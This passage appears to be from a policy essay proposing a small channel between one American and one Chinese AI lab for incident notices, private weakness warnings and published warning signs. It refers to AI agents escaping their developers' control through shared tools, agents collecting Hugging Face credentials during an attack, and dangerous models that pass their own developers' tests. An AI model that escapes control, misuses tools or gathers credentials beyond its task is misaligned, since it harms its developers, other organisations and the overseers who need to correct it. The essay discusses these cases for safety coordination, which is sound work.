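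The Center for American Progress wants both governments to commit to publishing their latest research on aligning and controlling AI models. It argues that a country gains no lasting advantage by hiding such techniques, because secrecy raises the risk that someone else will build a model nobody can control. Publishing might be worthwhile even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese labs could use the research in open-weight models that people download worldwide.

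That argument is convincing for warning signs and simple tests, but weaker for techniques that would also help a rival catch up, as reinforcement learning from human feedback could. A lab can avoid most of this problem by publishing what went wrong and how to check for it, but not the training method.

The Center for American Progress also calls for more than publication. Besides its "red phone" for emergencies, it proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions, even though OpenAI had already published a 37-page report on the attack.

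Publication is usually slower than a private warning, because a company's lawyers and press office want to review public statements first. OpenAI quickly took public responsibility for the July attack, but the victim had already disclosed it. A lab has much less reason to hurry when nobody outside it knows about an incident. A public post also won't wake a duty officer in Hangzhou, who may not see it until the next morning.

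Some warnings have to stay secret until the danger has passed. If a lab publishes a working jailbreak or an unpatched software flaw, attackers can use it before anyone fixes it. Other criminals might also learn from a public notice of stolen weights that there is something to buy. A private message can leak too, but the sender chooses its few initial readers, and most of them have a reason to fix the problem.

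A lab also can't get a reliable answer by publishing. OpenAI could not have posted the Hugging Face credentials its agents had collected and waited for someone to confirm they were real. Answers also show how well the other side understands a danger. Sheehan says a dialogue often makes clear whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even though nobody can take its promises on trust. If a Chinese engineer responds to a warning by asking which shared tools the agents used, the American lab learns that he knows where to look for the problem.

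### The smallest package

Each item below covers at least one of the four scenarios that would otherwise go unanswered.

| Item | What the labs exchange | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A tested contact | A daily test call and a receipt for every message | Opinions and promises |
| An incident notice | News of escaped agents or stolen weights, with signs to look for | Model design, training methods, attack code |
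| A private warning about a weakness | A description first, then the working input when someone is ready to test it | Flaws in products the receiver doesn't make |
| A published warning sign, with a call for questions | The behaviour and a simple test for it | The training method and any weapons questions |

The tested contact comes first because the incident notice and the private warning are useless if nobody reads them. The receiver only has to confirm receipt. This protects a Chinese engineer who may be legally barred from saying what the agents reached, and the American lab still learns whether it has to try another route.

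At first, a lab should send an incident notice only when AI agents are operating outside its control or criminals appear to have stolen model weights. Other events may deserve a warning, but a short list is easier to clear with lawyers and to test in a drill. The lab sends its own government a copy, and it notifies its rival even if the rival has never sent a notice.

The private warning covers only weaknesses in the receiver's own products, which keeps a Chinese sender within China's 2021 rules on software flaws. This limit also makes leaks less likely, because the input that triggers a weakness goes only to a lab that can fix it. If the weakness is in software that both countries use, the finder should report it to the maintainers instead.

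The labs can publish the warning sign without also sending a private message, but they should hold an hour-long call a week or two later so that engineers can ask about anything unclear in the report. Before the call, each lab's lawyers should agree on which subjects its engineers may discuss. An engineer who can't answer a question can decline.

The package leaves out several exchanges that may be worth adding later. Labs can respond to all four scenarios without testing each other's models or setting up a clearinghouse. Methods for bringing out hacking ability fail on leakage, as in the invented example, and tests containing weapons knowledge would probably fail for the same reason. Political support for sharing them would also be hard to find. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said in November that keeping American labs ahead was the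 best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The package also should not include a promise to slow down, which would create antitrust problems and confirm Chinese suspicions about American motives.

One lab from each country is enough for a trial. Alibaba would be the most useful Chinese partner because of its cloud business, but it is one of the hardest choices for an American executive to defend, given the accusations of distillation and the sanctions on its Singapore subsidiary. DeepSeek faces similar accusations. The Shanghai AI Laboratory might be easier to approach because it already tests models from both countries, but it has less influence over commercial servers, and its staff may face stricter secrecy rules. The American lab should ask each candidate which organisations it could reach outside working hours, and choose between them on that basis.

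### Signs that the package is the wrong size

The labs could review the trial after a year by comparing when each notice arrived with when the victim discovered the problem. If most victims already knew, the notices came too late to help, and the labs should improve their monitoring before they add anything to the package. If the notices arrived early but the receiver often couldn't act, the form needs more detail or the channel needs more members, such as hosting companies.

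A repeated accident would be the clearest sign that the package is too small. Suppose a Chinese lab's agents escape through a shared tool, and an American lab had seen its own agents misuse the same tool months earlier but had not reported it because no outsider was affected. The labs should then add near misses to the triggers. The package would also be too small if dangerous models kept passing their developers' tests and failing outsiders' tests. That would give the labs a strong reason to start comparing their tests.

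The package would be too large if attackers exploited a weakness between a private warning and the fix, or if a rival used a notice to improve its own agents. The labs should then drop the item that caused the damage and keep the rest. If either government punished an employee for acknowledging a message, the labs would have to stop private messages and rely on publication until they had written permission.

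The incident notice might also become unnecessary. If the government channel starts delivering technical warnings within an hour or two, and engineers on both sides can ask questions through it, two labs will gain little from a separate channel.

A year without notices would prove little, because real emergencies are rare and a lab can hide them. Even 20 notices without a leak would be consistent with a leak rate of up to about 14 percent. The labs can learn faster from drills, in which one lab sends a notice marked as a test at night and measures how long the other takes to find the right person.
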